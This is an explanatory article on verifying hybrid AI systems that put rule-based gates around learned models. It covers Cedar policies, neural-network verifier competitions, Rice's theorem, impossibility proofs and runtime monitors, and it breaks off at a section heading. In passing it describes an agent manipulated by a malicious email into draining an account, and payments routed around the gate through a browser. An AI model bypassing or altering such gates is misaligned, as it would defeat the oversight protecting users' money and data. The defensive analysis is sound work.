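# Verifiability and generality in AI systems that add rule-based checks to learned models

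## What a rule-based check adds to a learned model

A hybrid AI system combines a learned model with a set of explicit rules. The model handles open-ended work such as reading a request, drafting a reply or choosing which program to run, and the rules determine whether its output is allowed. Engineers build systems this way because the two parts have opposite weaknesses. A modern language model will attempt almost any task described to it, but nobody can prove in advance how it will behave. A computer can prove a good deal about a short set of rules, but those rules cover only the cases people could specify when writing them.

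Such systems belong to a wider family called neuro-symbolic AI. "Neuro" refers to neural networks, and "symbolic" refers to an older tradition that represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules and that produced the expert systems of the 1980s. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, describes the hope of combining statistical learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning to make systems that are effective, interpretable, reliable and accountable. Under the survey's strict definition, a neuro-symbolic system must contain symbols with defined operations, such as logical rules or executable programs, and those operations must take a direct part in training the model or producing its output. A chatbot that looks up a web page before answering doesn't qualify, nor does one that only writes out its reasoning in English.

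Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a rule-based check that sits between an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) and the tools it calls. The check became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

### Models, rules and specifications

A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A spam filter, for example, is trained on many messages that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted, and no line of its program defines spam. The language models behind chatbots work on the same principle at a much larger scale.

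A rule is an explicit condition that a computer can evaluate and a person can read. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online shop that allows a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal goods. A predicate is a yes-or-no fact that a rule checks, such as "this customer has Platinum status".

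A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The same shop might specify that its assistant never refunds $500 or more, and never refunds an order older than 90 days. The checker is the part of the hybrid system that checks the model's proposals against the specification.

A checker is sound if everything it approves satisfies the specification, and complete if it approves everything that satisfies the specification. If the shop's checker looked only at the amount of a refund, it would be complete but unsound, because it would approve a $40 refund on an order from two years ago. This kind of error is called a missed violation. If the checker kept the 90-day condition but lowered the limit to $100, it would be sound but incomplete, because it would refuse a valid $400 claim. This kind of error is called a false block.

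Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that rejects every request is sound, because it never approves anything wrong. A sound checker that also approves most of the requests it should is hard to build.

### An assistant that sends email and moves money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, uses an example in which the difficulty varies sharply from one rule to the next. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a given address and one that transfers a given amount to a given recipient. Three policies bind it:

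- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It must never let the total it transfers to any one recipient in a day exceed a cap.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

The checker here is a gate, which allows, blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect. The timing matters because nobody can recall a sent email or, in this example, a completed payment. All three policies are safety properties, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterward can repair it. A requirement that every payment *eventually* get a receipt is not a safety property, because a missing receipt might still arrive later.

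A counter settles the daily cap. For each recipient and each day the gate keeps a running total, which starts at zero. When the model proposes a transfer of *v*, the gate tests whether

total so far + *v* ≤ cap

and, if so, lets the transfer through and adds *v* to the total. With a cap of $1,000, payments of $600 and $300 to the same person pass. A further $200 does not, because it would bring the total to $1,100, though $100 still would. The gate needs a trustworthy clock to know when the day ends, but it needs no understanding of what the money is for. The revocation policy is simpler still. One stored bit records whether the user has withdrawn access.

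Only half of the email policy can be checked exactly. A program can look up whether an address is on the approved list, but whether the text contains personal data depends on what the text means. A pattern-matching program can find a sixteen-digit card number, but it will miss "the man who runs the bakery under my flat has started dialysis", which identifies someone and reveals a medical condition without using a name or number. In Ray's account, only a fallible judge can evaluate such a condition. The judge, typically another learned model, scores the message, and the gate blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless mail. The gate's logic is still exact, but one of its inputs is now an estimate, so the check itself usually depends on a learned model.

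### Where a check can sit

A gate on actions is one arrangement, but designers can place a check at any of five points. The placement determines how much information the checker has and how late it is to correct a problem it finds.

| Position | What the check examines | In the email and payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| On the model itself | The trained network, before anyone uses it | A proof that no input can make the network propose a transfer above a fixed limit |
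| On its inputs | What reaches the model | Removing names from a document before the model processes it |
| On each next step | The options open to the model at that moment, such as the next word or move | Offering only approved addresses when the model fills in a recipient |
| On each action | One complete proposal, just before it takes effect | Comparing a transfer with the day's running total |
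| On a finished answer | The whole output, before anyone relies on it | Recomputing the totals in a monthly statement |

Designs can also be classified by whether the symbolic part runs before, after or alongside the neural part, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026). Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, describe the first two arrangements for a "shield", a checker that guards a system trained by reinforcement learning. A shield that runs before the system limits its choices to safe actions, while one that runs after it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

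A product can place checks in more than one position. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the AWS gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny. It also checks each call to the remaining tools against the rules.

Where a constraint is applied in a system does not determine how strong it is. Mättas and colleagues record strength separately, classing each constraint as soft (a penalty that discourages violations), enforced (a hard filter) or certified by a check or proof. For example, penalising a model during training for leaking addresses makes leaks rarer but does not prove that its next email won't leak one.

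### What "verified" can refer to

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, instead of testing it on examples. Testing covers a finite sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input, as *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. When a developer calls a hybrid system verified, the proof may concern the learned model, the checker, or the behaviour of the two together, which are very different achievements.

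Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance, but Guo and colleagues judge this approach intractable for large language models unless the models are heavily simplified first. The checker is much easier to prove things about because it is small and people designed it. AWS writes its rules in Cedar, a language that leaves out loops and stateful operations so that a computer can analyse any set of rules written in it. *Cedar* (2024) describes a sound and complete encoding of such rules into logic, which lets a tool prove, for example, that a rewritten set of rules permits exactly what the old one did.

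A proved gate gives a useful guarantee about the model and gate together because it requires no assumption about the model. Even if the model makes a mistake or is manipulated through a malicious email into trying to empty the account, no recipient gets more than the cap in a day, provided that the running total and the clock are right and every payment passes through the gate. AWS's advice to treat the language model as an untrusted actor rests on the same reasoning.

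The provisos also mean that a verified checker does not make a verified system. Cedar has no stateful operations, so a Cedar rule cannot keep the running total. Another program must store the total and supply it with each request, and a proof about Cedar does not cover that program. The AWS gateway evaluates only the traffic routed through it, so payments an agent made another way, such as through a browser logged in to the bank, would go unchecked. For the email policy, the guarantee is relative to what the judge reports. Ray states explicitly that "certified" here does not mean "universal semantic safety".

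The specification can also be flawed. A per-recipient cap lets the assistant send the full amount to a hundred recipients in one afternoon, and a gate that enforces the cap perfectly will approve every transfer. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary programming. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) discusses an argument that most "provably correct" versions of leftpad, a tiny program that pads text to a given width, have bugs.

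Even the checker's own proof does not directly cover the code that runs in production. Cedar's developers proved their theorems about a model of it written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The production code is a separate program written in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers connect the two by feeding both the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. This is strong testing, but it does not prove that the two programs always agree. The proof work still exposed four bugs as the team modelled the part of Cedar that validates rules and proved it sound.

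Even when the proofs are good, errors can remain in code they don't cover, as a case from April 2026 shows. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using another AI agent to attack the library with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proof, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

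Proof-checking software can itself contain errors. Lean (2026) issued a fix on 22 July for a flaw in its kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could have made it accept a proof of a false statement. Such programs already had more direct ways to do that, and the flaw did not affect the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs.

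A proof can be useful even when it rests on unproved assumptions. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, lists the remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. The team argues that the list is itself useful because anyone who wants to trust the system can concentrate on a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. A hybrid AI system depends on more assumptions, and they are vaguer. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which pairs a language-processing model with proofs in Lean, must assume that both the learned scoring and the manual translation of patent claims into formal terms are correct. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which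 would extend proofs to a system's effects on the world, also need a formal description of that world.

### What "general" can refer to

"General", like "verified", can mean different things. A learned model is general if it can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts, which is the usual meaning of general-purpose AI, as given in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Rules are general if they have high coverage, meaning that they give the right verdict in a large share of the situations that matter. A hybrid system is general if it can still complete many tasks with the rules in place.

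The three can easily differ. The email assistant may be able to discuss medieval law and debug software, but its rules concern only two tools, so a buyer can't judge the rules' coverage from the model's breadth. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, repeat a warning from earlier work that a rule-based safeguard covers only the failures its designers foresaw. A designer can get excellent coverage by narrowing the job. If the assistant may only follow a fixed script for paying invoices, a page of rules will handle nearly everything that can happen. AWS objects that such a hard-coded workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model, because the result is a traditional application with a conversational front end.

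The trade-off is how much of what the learned model could do alone the hybrid system loses as its rules grow to cover more of the situations that matter and keep their proofs. The loss is not always large, because a rule that forbids only violations prevents no legitimate task. Losses occur when rules block legitimate actions by mistake, and some checks help the model finish work that it would otherwise have botched.

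Rule-based checks have improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. Handschuh and colleagues found that a small open model extracted facts from documents correctly 60% of the time alone but 45% of the time in a hybrid system, because a strict rule about quotations rejected correct values. They also cite planning experiments, published in 2024, in which a model alone produced workable plans in about 12% of cases. Giving the model the errors found by a sound checker raised the figure to 82% in one domain. In their own tests on simulated intake interviews, where rules determined each question and the conclusion, the hybrid system decided all 770 cases correctly. A model that applied the same rules from its instructions did about as well in interviews of up to 48 questions, but got only 39 of 60 cases right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The interviews were synthetic and most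 of the tests used a single family of models, so the exact interview length at which the rules began to help is uncertain.

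## How far the learned model itself can be verified

The most direct guarantee would be a proof about the model itself. If someone could prove that no input makes the assistant's language model propose a transfer above $1,000, the gate that blocks such transfers would be unnecessary. Designers put the check outside the model because no known method can prove this for a language model of useful size, whereas a gate only has to compare two numbers. The classic theorems of mathematical logic are correct but establish much less about real systems than this practical obstacle does, although people also justify outside checks by claiming that the theorems rule out verified general AI altogether.

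### How a verifier covers every input

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as

∀ x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

which reads "for every input x in the region X, the network's output f(x) has the property ψ". The verifier looks for a counterexample, and it proves the property by showing that none exists. It can't try the inputs one at a time. Even a region as small as "every photograph that differs from this one by at most one shade per pixel" contains more images than any computer could run, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead.

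Much of the difficulty in verifying a neural network comes from a simple function called ReLU. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds up the results and applies ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the network computes a different formula for each combination of on and off neurons.

A network of three neurons, adapted from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, is enough to show the procedure. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron compute

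h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z = h₁ + h₂

and the specification is that z never exceeds 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation carries ranges forward through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so z ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows both hidden neurons to reach 2 at once, when h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is −1.

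A better method keeps track of where each number came from. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU of a number y is never more than (y + 2)/2, a straight line. Replacing both ReLUs with that line gives

z ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5.

The verifier now splits the problem into cases. If the first neuron is off, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so z ≤ 2. If the first neuron is on, the straight-line upper bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the second neuron. With both on, z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only the first on, z = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The output is therefore at most 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs, and the specification holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where z is 2.

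A verifier that stops before splitting is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes has to answer "unknown" about a property that holds. Splitting makes it complete, given enough time, but every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Good bounds can eliminate most of these without examining them, as happened above when the first neuron was off, but they can't always do so. The general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would prove that P = NP, an open question. Memory can also be a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to verify a network with a single very wide hidden layer, whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes.

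### What verifiers could handle in 2026

A yearly competition called VNN-COMP compares these tools on hardware of equal cost, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One of its problem sets dates from 2017, when the makers of Reluplex, an early verifier, tested it on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

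The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from 275 parameters (the numbers that training sets) to 138 million. These are some of the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
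| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a photograph leave its label alone | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same, for road signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to selected pixels or all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

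Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, a design that language models share, yet the transformers were harder for the tool to verify. Transformers contain more kinds of operation that are hard to bound. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the people who assembled the transformer problems first removed the easy ones. They also removed most photographs with known counterexamples, so if a faulty tool answered "proved" every time, its errors would rarely be detected. That makes the result of another entrant, ACT, somewhat suspect, because it reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems.

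The kind of property being verified matters at least as much as the size of the model. Most of the image results cover only inputs very close to one photograph, so a proof about 18 photographs does not apply to any others. The aircraft properties are stronger because the inputs are physical quantities, so a region of inputs is a range of situations that an engineer can describe.

The sentence classifiers are the most similar to the email assistant. They judge, for instance, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A larger language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. For each sentence, the verifier checks a box that encloses the numbers for a set of rewordings. In 662 of 1,080 boxes, it found a point that the classifier labeled incorrectly, although some of those points may not correspond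 to any actual sentence.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included image classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One design, trained to tolerate changes of 2 parts in 255 to each pixel, labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and the verifier proved for 66.0% of the photographs that the network would still give the correct label after any such change. When developers trained the same design to tolerate changes of 8 parts in 255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

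Verifiers have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, the worst performer, excluding one unfinished entry, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, gave none. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks compute with rounded numbers. The organisers' longer-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

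### Why language models are still out of reach

Today's language models are far larger than any model in the competition, and they take text as input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a verifier that doesn't examine the model's internals must, in the worst case, try every text up to the permitted length, and the number of texts grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. A verifier that analyzes the model's internals can avoid listing them, as in the three-neuron example, but its bounds grow looser with every layer.

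Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they check one layer at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe to be the first end-to-end verification of a language model with 124 million parameters, the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. On the next larger version, with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Their results across several layers are also not strict proofs, because they rely on an error estimate from sampling, enlarged by a safety factor, instead of a guaranteed bound.

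The regions in that work are also extremely small. Zhang and colleagues vary the numbers that represent each token by 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other text lies inside such a region, so the certificate covers only one sentence and some nearby points that no user could type. Over wider regions, the property may be false, in which case even a better verifier could not prove it. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

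One remedy would be to limit how sharply a model's output can respond to its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would damage the model by blurring attention, which a transformer uses to pick out relevant earlier words. The paper adds that many step-by-step tasks depend on picking out those words sharply.

Even a much faster verifier would need a specification in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers can specify an aircraft's distance and speed as ranges of numbers, but nobody has a formula for the set of all texts that contain personal data.

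### Rice's theorem

The theorems concern a more ambitious goal, a single procedure that could verify every program. Rice proved in 1953 that no such procedure exists for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

The email policy shows why. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program ever emails personal data. Take any program Q that sends no email, and write a new program that first runs Q and then emails someone's medical records. The new program breaks the policy exactly when Q finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any such Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved has no general solution, so the procedure cannot exist.

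Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem covers only how a program behaves, not how it is written. For instance, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Safety concerns behaviour, so the theorem applies to it.

Although no algorithm can decide whether every possible program is safe, a verifier can still prove many programs safe and answer "don't know" about the rest. People can also prove things about one particular program, as the seL4 team did for its operating-system kernel. Another option is to restrict the programs, as AWS did by leaving loops out of its rule language, Cedar. A single pass through a neural network is limited in a similar way, since it takes a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size. Whether it has a given property is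 therefore decidable in principle, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

### A program that consults its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use the same kind of reasoning to compare AI systems with people. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, a result that depends heavily on how they define these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain. It is *trusted* if people accept, as a scientific assumption, that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

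The problem they use is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it finishes on every input. Let A be the AI system, and assume for now that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. They construct this program:

```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose A answers "well-behaved". The program then loops forever, so the answer is false. A safe system cannot give it.
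2. A must therefore do something else. Whatever that is, the program returns 0 and stops, so it *is* well-behaved.
3. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow the first two steps, and so has a short proof that the program is well-behaved.
4. A can never give that answer itself. A human can provably solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

Trust is needed in step 3, because a person who was unsure whether A was safe would have no proof.

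The full version drops the assumption that A always finishes and never varies. The program receives another program P and a written record of A's work on P, instead of running A itself. It checks that A could have taken every step in the record, and this check always finishes. If every step passes and the record ends with "well-behaved", the program runs P on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is safe, this program always finishes, because it runs P only after A has correctly certified P. Suppose some valid record ended with A certifying the program itself. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

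Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network of points. They also relax the definition of safety to let a system state probabilities that are accurate to within 0.25. If such a system always finishes, it still always abstains on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

The proof is valid, but it relies on an unusual program that does the opposite of whatever A predicts, so any prediction A makes is false. A second verifier with the same abilities could give the right answer, because the program doesn't depend on its answer. Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this repair and reply that someone could build a new program around any improved system. The same method would work against people, since a program that waited for a particular mathematician's verdict and then did the opposite would make that verdict wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan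 don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The result also has little bearing on a gate that checks actions. "Safe" here means making no false claims, and a system can fall short of AGI, as defined here, by failing to solve one contrived problem. A gate that stops an assistant from exceeding its daily transfer limit provides a guarantee about the assistant's actions, and that guarantee can still hold if the assistant abstains on Gödel_program.

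### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint addresses a more practical question, whether a verified system will stay safe after it modifies itself. The preprint treats self-modification as a computable operation that turns one program into the next. Rice's theorem also applies to the property of *staying* safe, so no algorithm can predict in general whether a safety property will survive the change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general. On this argument, having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

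According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose building only finite systems that are guaranteed to halt, because one could in principle check every case of such a system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this makes any one fixed system decidable, but objects that a certificate for that system no longer applies once the system changes.

A more immediate difficulty with the proposal is that guaranteed halting makes an undecidable question decidable but leaves too many cases to check. A language model with limits on the length of its prompts and answers already halts every time, yet it has about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Guaranteed halting would help much more in a system whose designers also kept the number of cases small or gave it a structure that a proof could use.

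Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion holds only if the system may rewrite itself without restriction. A designer could instead require a proof of safety for every new version, and keep the old version running whenever the proof fails. The preprint discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and counts it among the sacrifices required for verification. The system would indeed have to reject some good changes that nobody had managed to prove safe, but the theorems don't show how many, or how much useful work would go undone. The loss could be small if the changes that matter are easy to prove safe.

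*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) takes this kind of argument too far when it concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. One of Yao's five arguments is that checking an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of verifying ReLU networks, yet the winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in its main part. People chose those problems partly because verifiers had some prospect of solving them, and a designer who wants a verified system can likewise build one that is feasible to verify.

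A gate is another way to keep a guarantee while the model changes. The proof of the daily transfer limit doesn't depend on the model, so the owner can retrain the model every week, or even let it rewrite itself, without redoing the proof. This holds as long as the model cannot alter or bypass the gate. The guarantee covers only policies that the gate can enforce from the actions it observes, and many policies people care about can't be enforced this way.

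## Which rules can be enforced one action at a time

A gate that checks one action at a time avoids the problem of verifying the model because it never examines the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) relies on this in a system where a client can hire another company's agent without being able to inspect it.

The gate decides on each action using only that action and a record of what has already happened. Some policies depend on what the model will do next, or on what it would have done if a customer had written something else, and no gate can enforce them.

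### Bad prefixes and safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that take effect, which may go on forever, and a prefix is the part of a run up to some point. A policy P divides runs into permitted and forbidden ones. A finite sequence of actions is a bad prefix if P forbids every run that starts with it. If the assistant may send one person at most $1,000 a day, transfers of $400, $500 and $200 to the same person on the same day form a bad prefix, because no later action changes the fact that the assistant sent $1,100.

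A policy is a safety property if every forbidden run has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every run x,

x ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can respond only by stopping it. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to stop a forbidden run after a finite number of steps, and it can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program may end first.

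Some policies can't be enforced one action at a time because compliance depends on what the system would have done in other runs. Suppose a clinic's assistant must not reveal a diagnosis, and it sends a patient's employer the message "back on Monday". The message reveals the test result if the assistant sends it only when the test comes back negative, but reveals nothing if the assistant would have sent it whatever the diagnosis. The run is the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only that run can't distinguish them.

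Engineers handle such policies by enforcing stricter ones that imply them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a gate for coding agents that labels files as public or sensitive and passes the labels from file to file. In its example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The gate allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. If a script reads a sensitive file and later writes another file, the gate treats the new file as sensitive even if the script copied nothing into it, which can cause false blocks. In two benchmarks, the gate stopped every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

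Schneider also found safety properties that no monitor can enforce, such as a limit on how many seconds anyone may have to wait for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can only stop the program, and time keeps passing. For the same reason, no monitor can enforce a rule that the email assistant must answer every customer within an hour. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

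### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor with more options can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, modelled monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it didn't attempt. Such a monitor can queue a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them once the whole series has turned out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

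That model covered only programs that eventually finish. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, from the same year, the three researchers extended it to endless runs and identified a large class of policies, called renewal properties, that a monitor can enforce by holding back actions. A renewal property permits an endless run exactly when the run passes through infinitely many points at which the program could stop and be in compliance. All safety properties are renewal properties. So is "a program that does anything must at some point record an audit", which isn't a safety property because a run that hasn't recorded an audit can still do so later. The monitor withholds all the program's actions until the program records the audit, and then releases them.

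Even in theory, a monitor cannot enforce every rule by holding actions back until the rule is satisfied. For example, a rule might require a program to eventually close every file it opens. A program could obey this rule but always open the next file before closing the last, so that at least one file is always open. The monitor would then never release the queued actions.

In practice, a monitor can delay an action only if it can simulate the action's result in the meantime. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't withhold an email until after the program has received the reply. File changes are much easier to delay. The gate that Sistla and colleagues built runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, intercepts outgoing network requests, and makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow them. This makes it possible to check what a command does,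 which is often hard to tell from its text, but not what the agent will do later.

### What a gate can enforce when actions are final

An assistant that sends email and moves money takes many actions that nobody can fake or undo. Ray works out which policies a gate can enforce when it must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't revise the decision. The theorem concerns gates that are both sound and complete. No sequence of proposals gets a violation past such a gate, and the gate never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies throughout. (Ray's word for completeness is "transparency".) For any policy P that permits at least one run,

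a sound and complete gate for P exists ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of good prefixes, the finite sequences of actions that don't begin with a bad prefix. RA[T; Π] is everything the gate can recognise with its memory. This memory has a fixed set of states, a limited number of stored values such as the name of the logged-in user, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient if the policy needs one. T is the kind of test the gate can make on these, such as comparing a total with a limit. Π is the list of predicates whose answers the gate receives from outside.

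To prove the theorem from right to left, suppose that P is a safety property and the memory can recognise its good prefixes. The gate keeps track of the actions that have taken effect. When the model proposes another, the gate checks whether adding it would produce a bad prefix. If so, the gate blocks the action and leaves its memory unchanged. Every violation requires a bad prefix, and none ever forms, so the gate is sound. A compliant run has no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks any of its actions and is therefore complete.

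The proof in the other direction is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a sound and complete gate exists for a policy that is not a safety property.

1. Some forbidden run x then has no bad prefix. However far x has gone, some continuation would still comply.
2. Let the model propose the actions of x one at a time.
3. At each step, the actions so far and the one now proposed are also the start of some compliant run. In that run a complete gate must allow the action. Here it has the same information, so it must allow the action here too.
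4. The gate therefore allows every action of x, and a forbidden run takes effect. This contradicts soundness.

The condition on memory follows from using the same gate to test finite sequences of actions, rejecting a sequence at the first refusal. A complete gate must pass every good prefix, since each begins some compliant run, and a sound gate must refuse the step that turns a sequence bad. A gate that is both sound and complete therefore recognises exactly the good prefixes, using only its own memory.

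A gate that can replace an action with a safer one may disrupt the model's work less than one that can only refuse, but it can't enforce any additional policies. A gate that makes some decisions at random is still limited to safety properties.

### The daily cap as an automaton

The gate for the transfer cap keeps its running totals in counters, one per recipient per day. With a cap of $1,000, a series of proposals might go as follows.

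| Proposed transfer | Test | Decision | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to Ana on Monday | 0 + 400 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | Ana, Monday: 400 |
| $500 to Ana on Monday | 400 + 500 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | Ana, Monday: 900 |
| $200 to Ana on Monday | 900 + 200 > 1,000 | Refuse | Ana, Monday: 900 |
| $100 to Ana on Monday | 900 + 100 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | Ana, Monday: 1,000 |
| $200 to Ben on Monday | 0 + 200 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | Ben, Monday: 200 |
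| $200 to Ana on Tuesday | 0 + 200 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | Ana, Tuesday: 200 |

The refusal leaves Ana's counter at 900 because the $200 never left the account, so the later $100 still passes. On Tuesday the gate starts a new counter for a new pair rather than resetting an old one, so no counter ever goes down.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, finds that existing runtime monitors provide only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. This limit comes from those tools, not from checking one action at a time. The cap gate checks one transfer at each step, but its guarantee holds over a run of any length because it stores everything about the past that the policy depends on.

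### Payments that must eventually be confirmed

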